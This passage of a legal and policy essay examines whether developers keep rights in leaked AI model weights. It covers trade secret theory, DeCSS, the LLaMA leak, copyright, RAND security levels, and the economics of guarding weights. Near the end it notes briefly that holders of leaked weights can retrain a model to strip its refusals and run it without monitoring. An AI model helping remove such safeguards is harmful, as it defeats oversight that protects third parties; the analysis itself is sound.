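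Lemley also insists that the law should protect only real secrets, which seriously limits protection once weights are public. He thinks inventors should rely on patents for products whose design is obvious on sight, such as the paper clip, and that courts should not give companies control over information everyone already has. The paper clip point doesn't count against the developer, because a model's weights stay hidden until someone steals them. But the concern about public information does, because judges who try to pull back weights that millions of people have downloaded will restrict a great many people for little benefit.

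### Robert Bone's case for relying on contract

Robert Bone, a law professor at the University of Texas, has argued since 1998 that none of these theories justifies a separate law of trade secrets. *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (Written Description, 2018) recounts his view that where trade secret law reaches beyond contract, it operates in a "normative vacuum" and leaves judges to police business morality as they see fit. He recommended limiting protection mostly to contract. In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014), he reviewed his critics' replies and remained unconvinced. He argued that broad protection could be desirable only if its benefits to society exceed its costs, and that nobody has enough evidence to tell whether they do.

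He doubted that trade secrecy adds much incentive, because businesses already have market reasons to develop commercial information. That is partly true of models, since a developer can earn money from a lead of even six months. He was also unconvinced that trade secret law encourages disclosure. A partner who receives a secret in confidence may learn from it but may not share it. If a developer lets a cloud company host its weights, customers get faster service, but the public learns nothing about how the model works.

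Bone reaches nearly the same conclusion as the libertarians, but from different premises. He does not claim that information cannot be property, or that strangers have a right to do as they like with their own computers. If good studies showed that binding strangers led to much more useful research with few drawbacks, he would have reason to support it, whereas Kinsella would still call it a violation of their property. Bone also does not need the title-transfer theory, so he can let a court order an engineer to keep her promise. A natural-law essay in favor of patents, published by the Federalist Society, also mentions in passing that contracts can secure trade secrets.

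Bone places the burden of proof on those who want trade secret law. Risch replies that if judges tend to arrive at efficient rules over time, the burden belongs on the critics, but Bone thinks the law is too recent for that presumption. A better reply for the developer is that protecting weights does less harm than protecting most secrets. An ordinary trade secret suit can make honest competitors fear that a court will mistake their own discovery for theft, and it can keep engineers out of jobs because of what they remember. Neither problem arises with weights, because nobody can rediscover or memorise them. A right limited to the file and close copies of it would therefore avoid much of the harm that worries critics, though there would still be disputes over merged models. Bone could accept all this and still ask for evidence of the benefits, which may be small if break-ins and solicited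 leaks remain unlawful anyway.

### Hackers, knowing users and innocent users

| Ground | Hacker | Knowing user | Innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom and contract | Bound, as a trespasser | Free | Free |
| Property from labour | Bound | Bound | Bound once she learns of the claim |
| Confidential relationships | Bound | Bound, but weakly once the file is public | Bound weakly, once she learns of the leak |
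| Incentives | Bound | Bound while the file is still mostly secret | Free until she learns of the leak, then as a knowing user |
| Contract and ordinary tort law | Bound, as a trespasser | Free | Free |

All of these arguments imply that a hacker must respect the secret, but for different reasons. Palmer and Bone can object to how he got in. Claeys, Paine and Lemley can also object to his keeping and running the file, so they could condemn him even if he had copied the weights without trespassing.

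A property right usually binds people who do not know about it, so someone who unknowingly buys a stolen watch has to return it. But Claeys also makes it a condition of ownership that the owner communicate her claim, and an app gives its customers no sign that it runs on somebody else's weights. Customers cannot respect a claim they have no way of noticing, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible only for what they do after finding out. Binding them earlier would add little to developers' incentives and would force everyone who uses an app to investigate its origins.

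The theories disagree most about the user who knows the weights were leaked or stolen. If the leak is recent and few people have the file, Claeys's, Paine's and Lemley's arguments all require her to respect the secret. Once anyone can download the weights, only the claim that the developer owns them still applies to her in full, and that claim depends on treating a file that use doesn't deplete like the water in a millstream.

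## What trade secret and copyright law do for weights after a leak

American and European trade secret law go well beyond the contract-only account, because both bind people who never agreed to confidentiality or broke into a system, if they knew or should have known that the weights were leaked or stolen. But the protection lasts only while the weights are secret, and a public leak can end that secrecy within days. A developer may then turn to copyright, although it is doubtful that anyone has a copyright in model weights.

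### Rules for people who made no promise

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue for misappropriation in federal court. The U.S. Code forbids acquiring a trade secret, or disclosing or using it without consent, if the person knows or has reason to know that it came through a thief or a breach of confidence.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943) gave member states until June 2018 to put similar rules into national law. It forbids copying electronic files without authorisation. It also forbids getting a secret in any other way that is "contrary to honest commercial practices", which would probably cover the photographers who flew over DuPont's plant. Later holders act unlawfully if they knew, or ought to have known, that the secret came "directly or indirectly" from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

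Under the contract-only account, the hacker's wrong ends with the break-in, and an engineer who made only a bare promise may owe nothing that a court can enforce. Under the American and European rules, both commit a new violation each time they disclose or use the weights while the weights are still secret. A court can order them to stop, whatever the engineer's contract provides about money, and a European court can also order them to destroy the file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, American courts may in some circumstances order a seizure before trial. Seizure would help most against an engineer who has the weights on a drive at home and has not published them.

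Under the contract-only account, the poster is not liable unless he was an accomplice. Under both sets of rules, he breaks the law by accepting a file he knows was taken without permission, and again by putting it online. A stranger who knowingly downloads the leaked file in the first hours is liable too, even if she never runs the model. She has reason to know something is wrong if she finds an unreleased model on an anonymous message board, but may not if she finds it on Hugging Face under what looks like the developer's own licence. Knowledge can be hard to prove, as xAI found in its failed suit against OpenAI.

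A customer of an app that runs on leaked weights is probably not liable, even if she knows about the leak, because she never has the file. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that a company that ran a program allegedly built from another firm's stolen source code had not used the secret in that code, just as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe. The app's owner cannot rely on this comparison, because he has the secret file and runs it.

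A contract-only theorist would object that if the stranger had no duty to leave the file alone before she read about the leak, it is hard to see how reading about it could create one. A defender of the law can answer that she had the duty all along and her ignorance excused her, which is how most people think about someone who unknowingly buys a stolen watch. But this answer assumes that the developer already had a right in the secret that binds everyone.

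### People who learn of the leak later

Both sets of rules judge a user by what she knows when she uses the secret, as well as by what she knew when she got it. Suppose a European start-up buys a model from a dealer who claims to have a licence, and builds a translation service around it. Six months later, the developer writes to say that the weights are stolen. The directive does not require the start-up to pay damages for those six months if it had no reason to suspect anything, but the start-up acts unlawfully if it keeps using the model after receiving the letter.

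A court may let the start-up pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop using the weights, provided that stopping would cause it disproportionate harm and money would be a reasonably satisfactory remedy for the developer. The compensation cannot exceed the licence fees the start-up would have owed for the period in which the court could have prohibited use of the weights. If a licence would have cost €50,000 a month and the court could have prohibited use for six months, the start-up pays at most €300,000, even if the developer has lost far more. American courts may also allow continued use in return for a royalty, but only in exceptional circumstances.

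American law also has a rule for secrets that reach someone by accident. Suppose an employee of the developer uploads the weights to the wrong company's storage account. The company has promised nothing and used nobody else's machine, so the contract-only account lets it run the model. Under the U.S. Code, if the company realises before materially changing its position that the weights are a trade secret and arrived by mistake, it may not use or disclose them. If it had already built a product around them in good faith before realising this, the rule would not stop it.

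### DVD codes and the end of a secret

The best-known American case about secrets on the internet concerned a program called DeCSS. A system called CSS scrambled films on DVD to prevent copying, and the DVD Copy Control Association gave manufacturers the keys on condition that they kept the system confidential. DeCSS, which let people get around the scrambling, appeared online in October 1999. The association thought a Norwegian, Jon Johansen, had written it by reverse engineering one licensee's software in breach of its user agreement.

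Andrew Bunner read about DeCSS on a technology news site and put a copy on his website. He said he thought it would help Linux users, since there were no licensed DVD drives for Linux, and that he had no information suggesting it contained trade secrets. In November, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites and internet providers remove the program, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the time the association sued Bunner and others on December 27, at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries had displayed the program or linked to it. Protesters responded by handing out copies on disks at the courthouse and printing parts of the code on T-shirts.

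In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that trade secret law did not justify a trial judge's order that the defendants stop publishing a program. The trial judge had reasoned that if posting a secret online ended its protection, people who misappropriated secrets would post them as quickly and widely as they could. The Court of Appeal ruled after a dispute over free speech in the case had gone to the state's highest court.

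The association had no evidence of when Bunner posted DeCSS, so it could not show that the information was still secret at the time. If it was already public, he had disclosed no secret. The association argued that he should be liable even then if he knew that someone had obtained the information improperly. The court disagreed, because almost everyone knows about the alleged wrongdoing in a well-publicised case, and the general public could then be liable just for passing the information on. In any case, anyone who wanted the program could already get it by the time the association sued, so an order against disclosure could no longer protect anything.

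The ruling concerned a preliminary order, and the court stressed that it was not deciding the final merits. Posting a secret on the internet also does not always end its protection. If the weights sit on an obscure page for an hour before the developer gets them removed, and no rival or would-be user finds them, they may still be a trade secret. The timing of a download may matter too. A stranger who knowingly downloaded the weights on the first day, when few people had them, may have misappropriated a secret, while one who downloaded the same files a week later, after thousands of others, probably did not.

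The leaker is worse off than either stranger. In *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), a federal case that the California judges discussed, a company that had allegedly misappropriated a secret later published it. The court thought that everyone else might then be free to copy the secret, but that the company could still owe damages. European law makes a similar distinction. A court must lift an order against someone if the information has become public for reasons that cannot be attributed to that person, directly or indirectly. A hacker who published the weights therefore cannot escape an order because they are now public, but a stranger who downloaded them afterwards can. Someone who helped spread the file by BitTorrent on the first day falls somewhere between the two.

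The developer's largest claim is therefore against the person least able to pay it. The California judges shared another judge's worry that an anonymous or penniless person could destroy a valuable secret, "leaving no one to hold liable for the misappropriation". The trial judge was right that their rule treats the people who receive a secret more leniently if the leaker publishes it to everyone than if he sells it to one rival. But the alternative would treat everyone who shares already widely available information as a wrongdoer.

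A developer could try to distinguish weights from DeCSS. The federal definition covers information that others cannot readily ascertain "through proper means", a phrase missing from the California statute that applied to Bunner. The developer could argue that nobody knows a trillion numbers and that downloading a stolen file is not a proper means. The argument is ingenious but close to circular, because the download is improper only if the file is still secret. It would be harder to make in Europe, where information is no longer secret once it is "readily accessible" to people in the field.

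Present law reaches nearly the same result as Kinsella for a stranger who arrives late, though the reasons differ. Under the law, she would have had a duty if she had arrived earlier, while Kinsella thinks she never had one.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta reached this position quickly in 2023. On February 24, the company offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. It approved applicants case by case and sent them the weights. The largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the four models together took up about 236 gigabytes, roughly a ninth of the size of the two-terabyte file in the invented case.

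The following Friday, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that it quickly spread across the internet. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

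Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, did much to spread the weights further, and later posted a transcript of an interview about it under his online name (shawwn, 2023). He had started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found a download link that Meta had sent to an approved researcher, apparently the leaker. The link still worked, so he downloaded the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second and told everyone else how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and changed his download script to fetch them from there. He assumed thousands of people used it.

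A contract-only theorist would judge these two steps differently. Meta had given the link to someone else, so using it to download the files looks like using another person's password to enter Meta's computers. The later downloads came from storage that Presser controlled and did not use Meta's computers. Trade secret law does not separate the two steps by whose computers were used. If the weights were still secret that weekend, offering them to the public was a disclosure by someone who knew they had leaked.

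Meta would also have had to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the release seemed to have had minimal protections and that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead. A company can send a file to many outsiders and still keep its trade secret, since each of them can promise to protect it. But the more people receive a copy, the more a court might expect the company to do to prevent a leak.

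Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta filed takedown requests. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. The best-documented request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), which an agent sent to GitHub on March 20, 17 days after the torrent appeared. The agent demanded that GitHub remove Presser's repository, the project page that offered his download script, and claimed that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore processed the notice against the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's.

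Meta based its notice on copyright, probably because copyright law has a takedown procedure and trade secret law has no equivalent. Under a 1998 American law, a website can avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. The copyright owner need not go to court first, and the website has a strong reason to comply without examining the claim. But removing the script did not remove the weights from the torrent or from anyone's computer. Three months later, the senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world.

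### Whether weights can have a copyright

Opponents of the notice argued that Meta had no copyright to enforce. One weak reason they gave was that Meta had trained LLaMA on publicly available data. An author can have a copyright in a book based entirely on public records. Much of the data was also under copyright, including the pirated books in Books3, a collection Presser had compiled. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against copyright law for everyone else.

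A better objection is that no human wrote the weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing an AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026 (Kilgour, *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI*, 2026).

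That decision does not settle the question for weights, because a developer would name its engineers, not the training program, as the authors. The engineers choose the data, the design of the model and the settings for training. A photographer has a copyright in her picture even though she does not place each pixel, but her choices of subject, angle and light are visible in it. The engineers' choices affect how well the model works, but the engineers could not predict or explain any particular number in the file. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, accordingly says that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright in the United States. It says a patent is also unlikely, because weights are bare numbers.

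Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal commentary on European law, focuses more on the function of weights. It describes each weight as a simple instruction that can be expressed only as that number. Under European case law, something whose form follows entirely from its technical function is not original, so copyright does not protect it. This objection is less convincing because a second training run with a different random start would produce different numbers and an equally good model, so the function does not dictate these particular numbers. But chance and the training program selected them, so the weights still lack a human author.

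The software that loads and runs the weights is ordinary code, so its developer can hold copyright in it. That copyright does little to protect leaked weights, because other people can write their own software to run them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies have turned to trade secret suits partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect their technology poorly.

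### The European database right

European database law might also protect weights. Since 1996, it has given database makers a separate right that requires no originality. For 15 years, a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from copying or republishing a substantial part of them. The right does not depend on secrecy or on a promise, so if it covered weights, a developer could use it against a stranger long after a leak. It could also apply to derivative models that still contain a substantial part of the original weights.

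The commentary argues that weights could qualify as a database. The legal definition covers collections of numbers, and in 2015 the EU's highest court accepted that a map could be a database because the information in it was valuable to people who extracted it. Training a model is also very expensive. But the materials in a database must be independent, meaning that people can separate them without destroying their value. One parameter out of a trillion conveys no useful information by itself, unlike the position of one path on a map, which a walker can use.

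The investment requirement is an even bigger problem. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the same court held that only money spent finding and collecting existing data counts, not money spent creating data. A developer spends its money producing numbers that did not exist before training. One reply in the commentary is that the weights represent information already present in the training data, which has some force. Another is that the numbers themselves already existed and training merely organised them, but by that reasoning an author merely organises words that were already in the dictionary.

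Even if the argument succeeded, only companies and individuals based in the EU could use it. Mistral could have claimed the right over the leaked Miqu model, but an American developer could not do so merely because someone had downloaded its weights in Paris.

### Whether weights contain other people's works

Lawyers are still offering predictions on whether a developer has a copyright in its own weights. In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled on a different question, whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that training can leave such a strong imprint of a text on a model that the model can reproduce it. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a London court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of its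 training pictures. American courts have not yet addressed this question.

In the Munich court's view, a model can contain a copy of a song or a book. If it does, anyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if she never asks it for the text. Lemley and Cooper make this point about openly released models, and it applies equally to leaked ones. Oddly, the songwriter might have a copyright claim against someone who downloads leaked weights even though the developer would not. In the United States, the downloader could argue that her copy was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model, so the problem may be limited to texts that the model has memorised almost word for word.

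### Meta's later licences

Meta kept releasing model weights after the leak. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported at the time that the company would continue its open research. In July 2023, Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and it released several later generations in a similar way.

The licences still treat the weights as something Meta owns. For Llama 3.1, Meta listed the trained weights among its proprietary materials. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* forbids users to generate spam or to pass off the model's output as human work. It also denies people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models that handle images. The online discussion *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* quotes a passage that grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or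 other rights" without specifying what those rights are.

Publishing the weights ends any trade secret in them. If Meta has no copyright either, its licence can bind only the people who accept it, so developers of open models may already have only the legal rights that the contract-only account would give them.

Meta has nevertheless continued to assert its rights. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that in 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which had published modified versions of Llama models. The project removed the models from every repository it controlled, so no court had to decide what, if anything, Meta owned.

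## Security as the protection of last resort

A court can punish a leaker and order a company to stop running a stolen model, but it cannot find and erase every copy of a public file. This suggests that rights do little for a developer, and that its only real protection is to keep its weights from getting out.

The claim confuses the fact that rights in leaked weights are hard to enforce with the moral judgement that the developer has no right to enforce. Police seldom recover stolen bicycles, but the owners still have a right to them. Conversely, if Kinsella is right that strangers may run leaked weights, it would be unjust for a government to use even an excellent detection method against those strangers. The difficulty of enforcement therefore does not support the contract-only account. A right that no court can enforce may still affect what people do, since someone who believes that running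 a leaked model wrongs its developer has a reason to delete it even if nobody would find out.

### How developers guard weights

The simplest measure is to give few people access to the weights. Researchers can usually work with a model through an interface that does not let them copy its weights. Anthropic (2023) publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. In an October 2024 entry, the company planned to end permanent access to weights. Employees would instead get temporary access after giving a reason, confirming the request with a hardware device and getting approval. Nevo and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

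Encrypting the weights makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them then. Confidential computing uses chips that decrypt the weights only inside a protected area, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

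Developers can also limit how fast data leave their servers, because a model's answers are far smaller than its weights. At one megabyte a second, a server could send more than 300 answers of 500 words every second, but copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days. Some experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except disrupt legitimate work.

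Slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices the attempt. Security teams therefore log every use of the weights and set alarms for unusual activity. Some also plant decoys. Anthropic's 2024 plans, for example, included fake model weights that no honest employee would have reason to open.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

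| Level | Attackers | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, decoys, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
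| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers of security |

SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so the engineer in the invented case could probably take the file even from a company that followed every SL2 recommendation.

In 2024, the RAND researchers wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels and much less about the highest. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore useful for comparing precautions, but SL4 and SL5 are less reliable for predicting which attacks will fail.

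### What developers say about their security in 2026

Companies describe many of their security precautions but seldom say which RAND level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that this information is "not publicly stated anywhere" before giving her own estimate. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND-style levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, but this does not show that the company has reached them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists types of security controls without using the RAND scale.

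Anthropic has said more than most companies about its security. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company introduced a stricter standard, ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to stop people from obtaining the weights illicitly. That month, Anthropic also amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under a state's control, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Claiming to meet ASL-3 is therefore not the same as claiming to meet SL3 in full, despite the similar names.

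Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, reports that the company now thinks some of its old commitments, such as RAND-level security, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. This concern about competition is reasonable, but it also suggests that a developer acting alone may stop well short of the security it would recommend for the industry.

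Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These changes are substantial, but Anthropic does not say they would stop a determined state.

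Researchers are still working out what the highest level of security would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, offers the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. So if security is the protection of last resort, developers in 2026 have to rely on protection they have not shown they have against the strongest attackers.

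### What rights can do without recalling the file

Legal rights cannot bring every copy back, but they can make leaks less common and less damaging. They can deter theft, since even an engineer who could never pay for the damage may fear prison. Ding's sentence of just under a year shows that the threat of prison is real, but that threat may be modest compared with a $10 million bribe.

A large company has more reason than a hobbyist to obey the law. It has assets that a court can seize, investors who ask questions and hundreds of employees who might report it. To replace its own model with a stolen one, it would have to hide the new model's origin from nearly all of those employees. It might still study the stolen weights in secret, but that is worth less than selling access openly.

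Large models need so much hardware that most people would run them through hosting companies, which the law can also act against. Suppose each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and costs $4 an hour. A two-terabyte file needs eleven chips to hold it, and sixteen would leave some room for the calculations. Running the model on sixteen chips for a month would cost about $46,000. Few private people would pay that, but a hosting company can spread the cost over many customers. Hosts are easy to identify and locate, and they have a business to lose. A law against knowingly running stolen weights may therefore prevent cheap access to the model even if anyone can get the file.

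This protection has limits. Publication can end the trade secret, after which a host may be free to sell access, and a host in another country may ignore the law from the start. Rounding the model's numbers also halves the memory it needs. But a law that keeps large hosts away for a few months may save much of the developer's income, even if it never removes a single copy. Mistral published a more capable model about six months after the Miqu leak, and by then few customers would have paid much for the leaked one.

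### Foreign states and anonymous users

An intelligence agency that steals weights does not fear a civil suit or need a commercial host. Other governments can impose sanctions or charge its hackers with crimes, but they cannot make the agency delete the weights, so the security claim is nearly right about this kind of thief.

A state that steals weights may do the developer little commercial harm. The state has good reason to keep its copy secret, both to hide the theft and to stop its own rivals from using the model. The developer then remains the only company selling access. The main victims, if any, are the people the state uses the model against.

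Developers can't enforce their rights against anonymous users because suing them costs too much. If a stranger gains $200 a year from a leaked model, no developer will spend thousands of dollars identifying her. Even if identifying users were cheap, the developer would have to pursue each one separately, often under different laws.

A developer's rights are weakest against states and private users and strongest against companies that want to do business openly. The security claim is only partly right, because these rights cannot recall a public file but do help the developer in other ways.

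### The cost of locks

If locks were free, a developer could simply use as many as possible. Their cost is the basis of an economic argument for trade secret law, which Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, set out in a simple model. David Friedman and William Landes are economists, and Richard Posner was a federal judge. In their model, a firm wants to keep the following total as low as possible:

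(p + q − pq)L + x + y

A firm's secret can get out through theft or another legal wrong, or through accident or reverse engineering, and the firm can spend money to reduce each risk. It should keep adding security until the last dollar spent saves only a dollar of expected loss. If a leak would cost $500 million, for example, another $1 million of security is worth buying if it cuts the chance of a leak by 0.3 percentage points, which saves $1.5 million in expected loss, but not if it cuts the chance by 0.1 points, which saves $500,000.

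A law against using stolen secrets makes theft less attractive, so a firm can spend less on security, sometimes much less. Suppose a developer would lose $500 million from a leak and can choose between basic security for $10 million a year and strong security for $60 million a year. The probabilities below are invented, and each covers every way the weights could get out.

| Law and security | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Security cost | Total |
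|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers free to use leaked weights, basic security | 20% | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| Strangers free to use leaked weights, strong security | 6% | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Knowing users liable, basic security | 8% | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Knowing users liable, strong security | 4% | $20 million | $60 million | $80 million |

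If strangers may use leaked weights, the developer buys strong security and its total cost is $90 million a year. If people who knowingly use them are liable, basic security becomes the less expensive choice, and the total falls to $50 million. Liability saves the developer $40 million a year before legal costs, but the weaker security raises the chance of a leak from 6% to 8%.

Some of the saving may be a loss to other people. Friedman and colleagues point out that when a secret gets out, competitors can use it and consumers may benefit, so a firm's loss is not always a loss to society. In the example, customers who would have had cheap access to the leaked model gain nothing from the developer's lower costs. Money spent on unnecessary guards is a clearer waste, because it buys nothing anyone else can use.

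Lemley makes a similar argument in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, with more evidence from business. He cites Robert Sherwood's 1990 study of Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection for secrets was weak. Companies there put up walls and hired armed guards. They also kept work in-house that outside firms could have done better, and hired relatives they trusted over more skilled strangers. Lemley adds that a company must pay to physically protect every secret, but goes to court only over the few that someone takes.

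Secrecy may do the most harm by preventing work. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, Posner (1991) considered whether Rockwell, a printing-press manufacturer, had protected drawings of its replacement parts well enough. Rockwell had given the drawings to outside machine shops, and about 100 of them turned up at a rival run by a former employee. The rival argued that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret because it let its 200 engineers and its suppliers make copies. Posner replied that if Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers might have had to share a single drawing, and that "perfect security is not optimum security". He thought a jury should weigh the benefit of further precautions against their cost.

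AI developers also have to give up other work to improve security. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy to strengthen its defences, and its product teams paused most new features. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the work took three months, their time cost nearly $19 million, and the delayed features may have cost more.

### Whether owners should pay for their own secrecy

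A contract-only theorist can accept all these figures and still object that the company that wants to keep a secret should bear the burden of keeping it. Johnson would add that a company that cannot keep its secrets should find another way to do business. A law that binds strangers shifts some of the burden to taxpayers, who fund the courts, and to the strangers themselves, who may no longer run certain files on their own computers.

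Police protection likewise spares homeowners the cost of higher walls, and few people object. But homeowners already have a right to keep burglars out, which the police help them enforce. The contract-only theorist denies that the developer has any comparable right against strangers. On this view, cheaper security is a benefit the developer wants at other people's expense. This reply is sound if rights come before any calculation of costs, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks legislatures may create property rights because they are useful.

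The economic evidence is also weaker than it appears. Many of the companies in Mexico and Brazil could not rely on the courts at all, so they had reason to fear their own partners and employees. Friedman and colleagues likewise predict that employers would hire relatives if the law refused to enforce promises of secrecy. A contract-only system that enforced such promises would remove much of the need for these precautions without binding anyone who had not made one. A system based on the title-transfer theory would remove less of that need, because it would not enforce bare promises.

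Weights are also easier to lock up than most secrets. A later RAND report notes that a company can keep its weights in one place, while know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Lemley concedes in a footnote that security measures may cost less than legal protection when the same measures guard many secrets. A frontier developer comes close to this, since one secure cluster can protect several models. Lemley thinks the exception matters less when a company has to share its secrets, as a developer does if it lets a cloud company or a government run its model.

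He also argues that legal protection helps people sell secrets. A buyer will not pay for an idea until she knows what it is, but once she knows, she no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. A legal duty of confidence lets the seller reveal the idea before the buyer pays. The paradox is less serious for a developer, because a customer can test a model over the internet without receiving the weights.

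On accidental leaks, the economists partly agree with the contract-only theorist. Friedman and colleagues think the owner can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than its competitors could check whether each thing they learn is someone else's lost secret. This is a good reason to deny a claim to a developer that puts its weights on a public server by mistake, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that recognises the file, because the origin of a two-terabyte model is much easier to check than the origin of an idea.

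Trade secret law probably reduces security spending least for the most capable models. A developer that fears foreign intelligence agencies needs strong security however the law treats strangers, because liability will not deter those agencies. The law may save more for a smaller company whose most likely thieves are employees and competitors. Besen and Raskind (1991), introducing the article by Friedman and colleagues, were "less sanguine" about the efficiency of intellectual property law and called for more empirical work. Their caution applies even more to weights, for which the costs and probabilities are largely unknown.

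### People endangered by a leak

A leak can harm people other than the developer. Nevo and colleagues warn that anyone who holds a model's weights can misuse it without restrictions or monitoring. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close abusive accounts. People with their own copy can train the model further to remove its refusals, and nobody sees what they ask it. An October 2026 CBS News headline, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes the same problem in models whose developers chose to publish their weights.

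A criminal who uses a leaked model to attack a hospital wrongs the patients. The harder cases involve people who only made the attack more likely. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He saw no obvious place to draw the line. If people had to avoid every risk of injuring a stranger, nobody could drive a car, but if no risk ever counted, someone could play Russian roulette on other people as long as the gun never fired.

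A leak can pose a tiny risk to each person but a large risk in total. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and publishing a model raises the chance of that attack by one in 10,000. The expected toll is one death. If the victims could be any of a billion people, each faces an added risk of one in a billion, far smaller than many risks that people impose on one another every day. It is hard to say that the leaker wrongs each of them, but it is also hard to say that the leaker wrongs nobody when the expected toll is one death.

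Nozick considered letting people take risks if they compensate anyone they injure. He thought this inadequate for some acts, partly because people would fear them even if they expected compensation. It is also inadequate for the engineer, because her $1 million would be trivial next to the damage from a catastrophe, and no payment compensates the dead. Nozick preferred to let a community forbid an activity that is too dangerous, provided that it compensates people whom the ban puts at a real disadvantage, such as a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would take nothing so important from the engineer, so probably no one would owe her compensation.

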